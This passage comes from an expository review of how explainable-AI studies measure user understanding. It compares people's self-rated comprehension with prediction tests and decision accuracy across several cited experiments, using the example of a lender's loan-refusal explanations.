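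Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of evaluators and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 5 against a 1 as a bigger disagreement than a 5 against a 4. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance due to real differences between the items. With the percentages assumed above, it is 0.30 for a single evaluator's rating and 0.68 for the average of five, which is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/5). Averaging several evaluators' ratings therefore shows which explanations are clearer more reliably than a single rating does, provided that the evaluators' errors differ.

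Evaluators can also agree because they share a mistake, and detecting this requires an outside standard, such as the human labels Kohli used. Alpha among Kohli's nine models was 0.55. The models were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers matched the human majority. Unanimous answers from independent voters of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

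Agreement between repeated runs of one model means even less. A program that always returns the same rating will show perfect agreement across runs, whatever that rating is. The developers can report this as repeatability, but it is not a substitute for agreement between five people.

### How noise hides a relationship

Low reliability also makes it harder to find out whether ratings predict comprehension. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

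observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

If ratings and tested comprehension truly correlate at 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.27. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.55. A study would need roughly 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, compared with about 30 for one of 0.5. A study with a panel of 12 would probably miss the correlation, and researchers could wrongly conclude that ratings and comprehension are unrelated.

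Researchers can make the test more reliable by adding questions. Doubling the number raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67 if the new questions are as good as the old. Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is false if, for instance, hurried participants are careless in both their ratings and their test answers. The corrected correlation also applies only to measurements without error, which the lender does not have. To predict an applicant's test result from her actual rating, the lender has to use the observed correlation of 0.27.

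### Who is on the panel

An interval around a score does not account for an unrepresentative panel. Four of the six test-takers in *INTERROLANG* had helped build the system. They could not raise their accuracy by being generous, but they knew the programs and the explanation methods far better than a new user would. In another part of the study, ten students rated the system's answers. All were research assistants at the authors' institute, though none had used the explained programs before.

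Goodwill can skew ratings more easily than test results. Colleagues may want the project to succeed, and even strangers often guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues hid which checklist was theirs and told the clinicians to assume that both methods predicted equally well. But each item on their checklists was worth one point, while the rival scores used other weights, and they acknowledge that clinicians may have recognized the difference. In the first block of the survey, they had also asked whether clinicians would use a checklist with one point per item, and whether they would use a score that required mental arithmetic. Those questions may have hinted at the preferred answer.

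An urban-sensing specialist can judge whether an explanation matches what a planning program did, which an ordinary driver could not, but experts can also fill gaps in an explanation without noticing them. A credit analyst who reads "Your repayments take up too much of your income" knows which repayments count and roughly where the limit lies, and may rate the sentence as complete even though a refused applicant would know neither. If the explanation is meant for applicants, a panel of analysts cannot represent its readers, however large the panel is.

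### What small panels are good for

A small panel can find serious faults before anyone pays for a larger study. If a fault would affect a share *q* of readers, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* independent readers is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With five readers, that chance is 83% for a fault that affects 30% of people, but only 23% for one that affects 5%.

Two of the panels above were useful in this way. The Howard explanation ended with a note that other schedules might violate different policies, and one participant objected that the explanation should include all the reasons for the decision. This objection suggests a specific fix that doesn't depend on whether the true share of satisfied readers is 47% or 91%. In *INTERROLANG*, students rated counterfactual explanations, which show how a text would have to change to get a different output, among the least helpful. Feldhus and colleagues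 traced the problem to a generator that often failed to change the output, and said that replacing it was the biggest opportunity for improvement.

The calculation assumes that readers would misunderstand different things, so a varied panel finds more problems than a uniform one. The lender would learn more from five refused applicants with different debts and levels of education than from five members of the development team. It could ask each applicant to explain in their own words why the program refused the application. If three of the five name the wrong reason, the explanation needs rewriting, even though five people are far too few to estimate what share of applicants would misread it.

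## Experiments that compare people's ratings with their tested comprehension

A lender can learn where an explanation fails by asking a few refused applicants to explain the decision in their own words. But that is too few people to show whether the applicants who rate the explanation highly are also the ones who understand the program. In a few larger experiments, researchers have collected ratings and test results from the same people.

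### Five explanation methods, tested and rated

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, wanted to know whether explanations help people predict what a program will do, and whether people can tell which explanations help. They trained 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten students came back to work with a different dataset and method, and after exclusions there were 39 tests with 2,166 answers. One task model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five explanation methods:

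- LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the program's behaviour around one input and lists five features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- Prototype shows the most similar known example and the features that make it similar. (This method only works with a program built around such examples, so these students predicted a different task model.)
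- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the program's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the program's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the program's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

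No earlier study had combined the four controls in this design. One prevents label leakage by keeping the explained examples in the forward test separate from the test items. LIME's explanation includes the program's estimated probability, so a student who saw it for a test item could read off the answer without learning anything about the program. Another control is a baseline in which students first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations.

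The third control balances the forward test so that the program is right on half the items and wrong on the other half. Without this, a student who recognised a positive review but knew nothing about the program could do well by giving the true label. Likewise, in the counterfactual test, the program's output stays the same for half of the altered inputs. The fourth control requires students to make a prediction for every input. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations apply to only a few easy inputs would look better than it is.

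Before seeing explanations, students predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for income. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations, and each method's mean rating on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Method | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating | Income: change | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
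| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a clear gain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, Prototype explanations raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points (1 to 18), and no other method had a clear effect. Chance alone would produce about one clear gain in 20 comparisons, and the study found two. No group repeated a test without explanations, so part of the gains may also come from seeing the same items twice.

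Students rated the explanations by answering the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They were told to judge whether the explanation showed the program's reasons, even when its output was wrong. Composite explanations had the second-highest mean rating for income, 5.10, but improved predictions by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal used the counterfactual test, in which students rated an explanation and made a prediction about the same case, to look for a link between individual ratings and correct answers. Across 640 pairs of rating and answer for film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. For income, with 515 pairs, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Adjusting for students who generally give high or low ratings did not reveal a link either.

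Hase and Bansal point out that finding no evidence of a link does not prove there is none. The data are compatible with a slightly negative link, no link, or an increase of 5 points per rating step. An increase of that size would add up to roughly 10 points between a rating of 4 and a rating of 6, about as much as the best explanation method added. The averages in the table are also inconclusive. Ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 across methods for each task, but this is very weak evidence because there are only five methods and each gain has a margin of error of around 9 to 13 points.

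The analysis also counted whether an answer was right, regardless of whether the explanation had changed it. If a student rated an explanation highly and got an easy item right, her answer counted in the explanation's favour even if she would have got it right without the explanation.

### Explanations of known correctness

When an explanation method fails to help, the explanations may be hard to use or wrong about the program. To separate these possibilities, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, invented both the data and the classification rule instead of using a real AI model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

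The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that covered 15% of its length, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the class. For a quarter of the participants, the heatmap was in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the part that mattered.

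Even with a correct heatmap, participants still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would average 50% correct. Afterwards, participants described the rule in their own words and rated five statements about the explanations.

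| Overlap of heatmap | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than with a correct heatmap. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

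Participants' self-reported understanding fell much less. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Yet nobody in those last two groups predicted more than 75% of the test curves correctly, and the group averages were close to guessing. A simulated evaluator that imitated these participants perfectly would have reported that more than a third of them understood the AI, even though they could barely predict its decisions.

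However, the reports were in the right order. If the lender had two versions of its explanations, one accurate and one mostly wrong, it might well have identified the better one from ratings like these, but it would have misjudged how many applicants understood either version.

Baer and colleagues also checked whether people within each group who gave higher ratings predicted better. Averaged over the four groups, ratings of the five statements each had a correlation with accuracy of at most 0.24. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with correct heatmaps. They were mostly near zero in the other three groups, apart from those for helpfulness, which reached 0.25 at 85% overlap and 0.22 at 55%. The researchers attributed these exceptions to sampling variation.

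The correlations could hardly have been high in the two groups with the worst heatmaps. Guessing by coin toss on 20 questions produces scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5. Most of the differences between participants were therefore due to luck, which ratings can't predict. The group with 85% overlap is more informative because some participants predicted well. Most of its correlations were still near zero, but with 51 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, so the experiment could have missed a modest correlation there too.

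Baer and colleagues then split the group with correct heatmaps by whether they predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 people who did, and at −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28. If this pattern holds, ratings would be a poor way to find the people who need a better explanation, though the researchers treat the result as exploratory. The subgroups are small, and dividing people by their test results distorts correlations with those results.

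The test is not a perfect measure of understanding either. Of the 23 participants who predicted well, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to put the rule into words, and others may have predicted well without grasping it. Buçinca et al. also found that doing well on such a test does not guarantee better decisions with a real system. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the misplaced heatmaps were just useless or drew people away from the right part of the curve.

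### Following an explanation and predicting the program

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) came closest to the lender's situation. It asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's AI system had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months, and divided them into four groups of 100. The first group received no explanation. The second saw a complete points table, which showed how many points each fact about the applicant was worth and the total needed for approval. The third saw Shapley values, which estimate how much each factor contributed to the refusal. The fourth saw counterfactual explanations, which described how the loan's amount or duration would have to change for the bank to approve it.

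Participants rated three abilities from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions about each, with one point for every right answer.

| Measure | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the algorithm (rated) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Know which factors helped or hurt (tested) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Could change the request to get the loan (rated) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
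| Know which changes would help (tested) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Could predict another decision (rated) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predict the effect of other changes (tested) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The points table raised all three ratings and all three test results. People shown Shapley values felt more able to change their request, but they were hardly better than people with no explanation at identifying which changes would help. People shown counterfactual explanations felt more able to predict other decisions than people with no explanation, but did worse on the test. John-Mathews suggests that these explanations direct attention to the amount and duration, and away from everything else the program uses.

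One test question asked whether the applicant should request 3,500 euros or 1,000 euros to improve his chances, and the correct answer, counterintuitively, was 3,500. This may be why the group without explanations scored only 0.49 out of 2 on the two questions about changes.

This experiment is a limited test of ratings because it used only one loan application and two questions per ability. It also compared group averages, so the published results do not show whether the people who felt able to predict other decisions were the ones who could.

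In another study, people's impressions matched their test results rather well. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation for programs that estimate the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". Participants also rated how easy the explanation was to understand.

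When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people answered correctly with a chart of how the prediction changes with two factors, 68% with a ranking of the most important factors, 53% with counterfactual explanations, and 50% with a display of the whole model. People also rated the chart and the ranking as much easier than the other two.

By contrast, when a statement went beyond the explanation, most participants failed to recognise that they could not infer the answer. Even with counterfactual explanations, where people did best, only 39% recognised this, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three options. For example, participants saw a ranking of factors and had to judge whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The ranking showed how important each factor was but not whether it raised or lowered the risk, so they could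 not infer the answer. The chart and the ranking, which people found easiest, were among the explanations they over-interpreted most.

Xuan and colleagues also asked how confident people were in each answer. When the information was in the explanation, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, with all four kinds of explanation. When the information was missing, people who answered incorrectly tended to be more confident, significantly so with the ranking and the whole-model display. As in the loan experiment, the match between ease and comprehension is across types of explanation, not individuals. It also rests on only one statement of each kind per explanation.

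These results suggest that people are better at judging whether they have followed an explanation than at judging what it leaves out. Prediction tests often depend on those omissions. In one of the film-review items used by Hase and Bansal, the program had classified a sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchor explanation consisted of the word "bittersweet". That explanation is easy to read, but the rule applies only to sentences containing "bittersweet", and the altered sentence replaced that word with "teary". Across the explanation methods, only seven of 13 answers correctly predicted that the output would change to negative.

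The explanation "Your repayments take up too much of your income" could fail in the same way. A refused applicant can understand every word and rate it 5, but still draw conclusions it doesn't support, such as that repayments were the main reason or that paying off one debt would get her the loan.

### Why people overestimate what they have learned

Psychologists call part of this problem the illusion of explanatory depth. The concept, from Rozenblit and Keil, describes people's belief that they understand something in far more depth than they do. People who use a zip every day may feel sure they know how it works until they try to draw one. Chromik et al. looked for the same illusion with AI explanations. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, people who read how much each factor had contributed to individual decisions overestimated what they had learned and drew conclusions about the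 program's general behaviour.

The order of the questions may therefore matter. John-Mathews sensibly collected ratings before the test so that the test could not influence them, but this meant that people rated their understanding before any question had exposed a gap in it. Ratings collected afterwards might agree better with the test results, but the lender would already have those results by then.

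People also seem to rate their understanding relative to the information in front of them. In *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 43 people received up to 36 short explanations of an Austrian system for estimating job-seekers' chances of employment. They rated their understanding before and after using the explanations, and worked on four tasks, alone or in groups. Twenty people's ratings stayed the same, 12 rose and 11 fell. Yet many said in conversation that they understood the system better than before. One person rated their understanding "good" both times, but described the later understanding as "much more informed now than the first superficial one".

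Schmude and colleagues call this calibrating understanding. It makes ratings hard to compare between explanations that contain different amounts of information. An applicant who reads a one-sentence explanation can feel that she has understood all of it. If she then reads two pages about income thresholds, credit files and missing data, she may learn much more but lower her rating because she now sees how much there is to know. In the Austrian study, one person whose rating fell from 4 to 2 solved three of the four tasks, while another who gave a 5 both times solved two. With so few people and tasks, these cases only illustrate the problem.

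Ratings bunched near the top of the scale are a statistical problem because people with the same rating can differ widely in comprehension. Half of the lender's simulated ratings are 5s. If half of the applicants also gave a 5, their test results might range from very poor to perfect. Bunching does not explain the results of Hase and Bansal's experiment, in which students used the scale widely. Their mean ratings were between 3.9 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale, with standard deviations from 1.4 to 2.1.

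### Asking without testing

Researchers still publish large experiments that measure only perceived understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*) showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps that explain AI predictions, once alone and once with a text written by a language model. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The experiment was otherwise well controlled, with a preregistered plan and a random order of conditions, and ratings rose in all seven scenarios.

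Participants didn't have to predict any outputs, so it is unclear whether the texts improved comprehension. They probably helped some people read the charts, since each text explained what the colours or bars meant. But they also included other material that could raise ratings. For example, the text for a heatmap of a circuit board ended with a report that such heatmaps had increased inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives readers a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works.

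Truss and colleagues also calculated that nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Since the same people gave both ratings at the same time, a generally favourable impression of the texts could have raised both without changing what people knew. The researchers acknowledge that their design did not measure people's mental models objectively.

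Such gains call for caution because, across the 97 papers with user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding but mixed effects on objective understanding. According to Schmude and colleagues, Szymanski et al. found that lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Kares et al. in which the best of three heatmap methods depended on whether they were compared by self-reports, prediction tasks or computed measures.

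### Whether better rating scales would help

Hase and Bansal collected ratings with a single question, which may be a noisy measure. Noise weakens any correlation with a test, so the true change in accuracy from one rating to the next could be larger than their interval suggests.

It has less force against the heatmap experiment, which used five statements. These correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, so people answered them consistently. If there are *k* statements, which correlate with one another at *r* on average and with the test at *t* on average, the correlation between their combined score and the test is:

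*kt* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

With five statements, *r* = 0.65 and *t* = 0.24, the result is 0.28. Since 0.65 was the lowest correlation between statements and 0.24 the highest with accuracy, the combined statements would have had a correlation with accuracy of at most 0.28 on average across the four groups. For participants with correct heatmaps, the same calculation gives a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5, if the statements were about as closely related in that group. This is a real link, but even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

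Noise in individual rating questions is therefore not the main reason the correlations were low. Responses to the five statements may all have reflected something other than understanding, such as how much people liked the heatmaps or how readily they agree with statements in general. A longer, less noisy comprehension test might still have revealed a stronger link in the groups where people could predict at all.

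The statements came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which many explainable AI researchers use. Baer and colleagues dropped two of its seven items because they did not fit the task, and note that nobody has validated the scale psychometrically. That would mean checking whether the items measure one thing, whether that thing is distinct from related attitudes such as trust or liking, and whether the score predicts what it should. The high correlations between the five statements suggest that the scale could easily pass the first check, but it could still measure poorly who can predict the program's decisions.

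A validated scale may well do better than a single question. It could include items about the limits of an explanation, such as whether an applicant knows which of her debts mattered or only that debts mattered. To show that the scale measures understanding, its developers would have to give it to people who also take a prediction test with a no-explanation baseline. They would need to test several explanations, including some wrong or incomplete ones, because ratings and test results have differed most for those.

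## Whether comprehension tests predict performance in real decisions

Prediction tests have so far served as the standard for judging ratings, but they are themselves a substitute for measuring how well people make decisions with a program. A loan officer sees the program's recommendation on her screen, so she doesn't have to predict it, only decide whether to follow it. If people who predict a program well don't also make better decisions with it, the lender can't infer much from a good test result about how its staff will use the program.

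### The same explanations in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports one experiment with a prediction test and another with decisions. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong about six of the meals.

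In the first experiment, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves without knowing the fat content. Eighteen of them worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

Everyone who received explanations saw two kinds, each for half of the meals. One kind, which the paper calls inductive, showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and people had to work out what the plates had in common. The other kind, called deductive, listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

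| | Predicting: similar plates | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: similar plates | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers, all meals | 64% | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

(The 74% and 73% follow from the separate results for right and wrong recommendations.)

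People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates, while people who had to make decisions themselves preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. When the AI was right, the second group's accuracy was about the same with both, 78% with similar plates and 81% with ingredient lists.

Explanations helped with decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation.

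Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks demand different amounts of effort, because nobody can predict the AI without studying the explanation, but people making a decision can just accept the recommendation. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, which may be why people shown those lists in the second experiment relied on the AI. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction test. This would fit the theory if talking made them study the explanations, but if all 11 had chosen at random, eight or more would have preferred the plates about 11% of the time.

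The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. These results are strong evidence that preferences in a prediction task may not carry over to decisions, but weaker evidence against the test scores. Two kinds of explanation tied on the prediction test and nearly tied on overall decision accuracy. The test did not detect a 15-point difference in how often people caught errors, but that difference rests on only three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation. The tasks also differed in more than effort, since only the first group knew the true fat content.

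### What people can do without predicting better

A prediction test may also miss some of what people have learned. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment struggled to remember during the test what they had learned from the explanations. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to give people a better chance to show what they had learned. Their 173 participants worked with programs that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do only slightly better than guessing at this task, so they have little prior knowledge to rely on.

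Participants first guessed the program's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the program became less confident in its output or reversed it, without changing what the review said about the stay. After each edit, they saw the program's new output and confidence. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw how the program responded to about 225 different texts over the session. One test review followed every two training reviews to reduce the load on memory. Explanations appeared only in training.

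One program was linear, which means it adds up a fixed weight for each word. Many researchers consider such programs interpretable by nature. The other was BERT, a neural network. The table shows how often participants guessed the output correctly and how well they edited the test reviews.

| Program | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Outputs reversed | Confidence reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
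| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear | Word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | The same, plus 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

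No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses, even for the linear program. The largest gain was 3.4 points (interval −2.0 to 8.8), so a moderate benefit is still possible. The explanations did differ in how much they helped with editing. For two of them, the researchers trained a separate linear program to imitate BERT and highlighted words according to its weights. One of these two groups also saw the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. Participants in that group guessed no better than people without explanations, but their edits reversed BERT's output about two and a half times as often. The editing gain for the original linear program was much less certain, at 3 points of confidence (interval −0.2 to 6.0).

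Arora and colleagues argue that people may learn a few links between words and outputs without knowing how all the words combine, which is enough to change an output but not to predict one. Someone can also follow a list of 40 words mechanically and understand little beyond it. Editing is still a test rather than a real decision, but it is closer than predicting outputs to what a developer does when looking for weaknesses in the lender's program.

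### Following the program and overruling it

Prediction tests create difficulties that a loan officer does not face. She can read the explanation while she decides, but test-takers often have to remember it because researchers hide explanations to prevent label leakage. Predicting can also require a lot of mental arithmetic. According to Arora and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. found that people could predict the output of a linear model of property prices when it used two features but not when it used eight. People could not correct the mistakes of any model in that study, including the two-feature one.

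Other difficulties appear only in real work. Participants in the hotel study had 90 minutes for 30 reviews, while a loan officer with a long queue may not read the explanation at all. The officer also knows things about lending that the program doesn't. Researchers try to keep such knowledge out of prediction tests, which is why Buçinca and colleagues gave people the true fat content. In a decision, it may be the most useful thing a person contributes. One of Buçinca's ingredient lists mentioned avocado and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets, so anybody who noticed had good reason to ignore the recommendation.

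*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about cars for sale, separates the ways in which people can use advice. They can follow or overrule it when it is right, and follow or overrule it when it is wrong. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the share of right ones that people follow, and *o* the share of wrong ones that they overrule. If there are only two possible answers:

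decision accuracy = *af* + (1 − *a*)*o*

For the similar plates, this is 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63, or 74%. For the ingredient lists, it is 73%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, the lists would have scored higher, at 79% to 77%. The order changes when the AI is right about 83% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the difference between 78% and 81% may be due to chance and people would probably treat a more accurate AI differently. But researchers should report *f* and *o* separately, because a single accuracy figure depends on how often the AI was wrong in the study.

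Some tests measure whether people can tell if the system is right. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) showed 50 people questions that a program had answered, half of them correctly. People judged 58.2% of the answers accurately when they saw only the question and the answer, and 63.5% when they also saw how the program had answered two simpler questions that made up the original one. Xie and colleagues call this a simulatability experiment, but judging whether an answer is right is closer to what a loan officer needs to do than predicting what the program will say.

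### Is prediction a minimal requirement?

Baer and colleagues, who tested people with misplaced heatmaps, accept that success on a prediction test may not carry over to decisions. They defend the test as a minimal requirement, arguing that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they can't help people predict an AI's behavior in a controlled setting, without domain knowledge or visual intuition to draw on.

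This is a good argument when the explanations are meant to teach a general rule. If applicants have read 20 of the lender's explanations and still cannot predict what the program will do with a simple new case, the lender should not claim that they know how it works.

The case for testing whether people can predict a program's decisions is less convincing when an explanation exposes a fault in one decision. Suppose an explanation shows a loan officer that the program read an income of 2,400 as 240. She can correct that decision, although she has learned nothing that helps her predict the next one. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a bank employee has to judge whether an AI improperly used a protected characteristic such as gender. An explanation could answer that question without showing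 how the AI weighs anything else.

Removing domain knowledge also makes the test harder. Someone shown a list that includes bacon can see that there is no bacon on the plate, but someone shown a highlighted stretch of a meaningless curve has nothing to check it against. An explanation could therefore fail in the abstract setting and still help an expert. The hotel reviews are another partial exception, since the cue words gave people a useful ability without improving their predictions. These cases don't refute Baer and colleagues, who write only that such explanations are "unlikely" to help, but they do mean that failing a prediction test suggests an explanation is useless without proving it.

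### Understanding and decisions in the same people

The best test would measure comprehension and decision performance in the same people. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to this with 306 people who each assessed ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that commented on the reasons for their first decision, or a chat run by a language model. The AI's advice was correct for 70% of the applications.

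| Interface | Final decisions correct | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat with comments | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

People with explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, and sessions with explanations took up to nearly three times as long. The three groups given a dashboard or scripted chat also rated the AI as more understandable and predictable.

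He and colleagues measured understanding with several self-reports and one objective measure. Among the groups given explanations, users of the language-model chat did worst on the objective measure and were the most likely to abandon a right answer. This is consistent with poor understanding leading to poor decisions, but in exploratory analyses across participants, greater understanding went with more over-reliance on the AI.

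That second result is less surprising given how understanding was measured. Most of the measures were of perceived understanding, and the one objective test was narrow. In that test, participants named the three factors that had most influenced their own decisions, and the researchers compared these with a ranking of the factors behind the AI's prediction. Someone who just adopted the AI's reasons would score well and would also tend to follow the AI when it was wrong.

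People can also make better decisions without feeling that they understand the AI better. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a control group classified 78% of items correctly. People who saw an AI's decisions with its confidence reached 82.5%, and those who saw them with the AI's assessment of its own abilities reached 81.5%. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the AI. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), another loan experiment, counterfactual explanations were less understandable to participants but improved the accuracy of their decisions.

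Averages can hide opposite effects in different people. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who do.

To find out whether people who predict a program's behaviour well also make good decisions, researchers would need to give the same suitable participants a full prediction test and a set of decisions that includes enough wrong recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, criticises the field's dependence on lay crowd workers and simulated AI systems. Both criticisms apply to the meal experiments, whose "actual" decisions were about hypothetical meals.

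### Matching the test to the claim

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others, so the lender should choose a test according to what it wants to claim. If it claims that explanations help developers find faults, it should plant faults in copies of the program. For example, one copy could ignore repayments on accounts less than a year old. The lender could then count how many faults developers find with and without explanations, and how many they report that don't exist. Prediction and editing tests are also useful here, because developers need to anticipate how the program will respond to unusual inputs.

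*Conversational Explanations* (2025) used another test that suits developers. Participants saw three image classifiers that made the same decisions about five images but gave different explanations, and chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new images. However, the researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers gave more reasonable explanations. The test therefore measures whether people can recognise a reasonable explanation, but not whether reasonable explanations usually come from accurate classifiers.

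For a loan officer deciding whether to rely on a recommendation, the criterion should be the quality of her final decisions. Researchers should report *f* and *o* separately and compare the results with those of a group that sees recommendations without explanations. If the program is right 95% of the time, 20 ordinary applications will contain about one error, far too few to estimate *o*. Researchers can include more errors and then use the program's real accuracy in the formula, although officers who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The lender may also want to weigh wrongly approved and wrongly refused loans differently.

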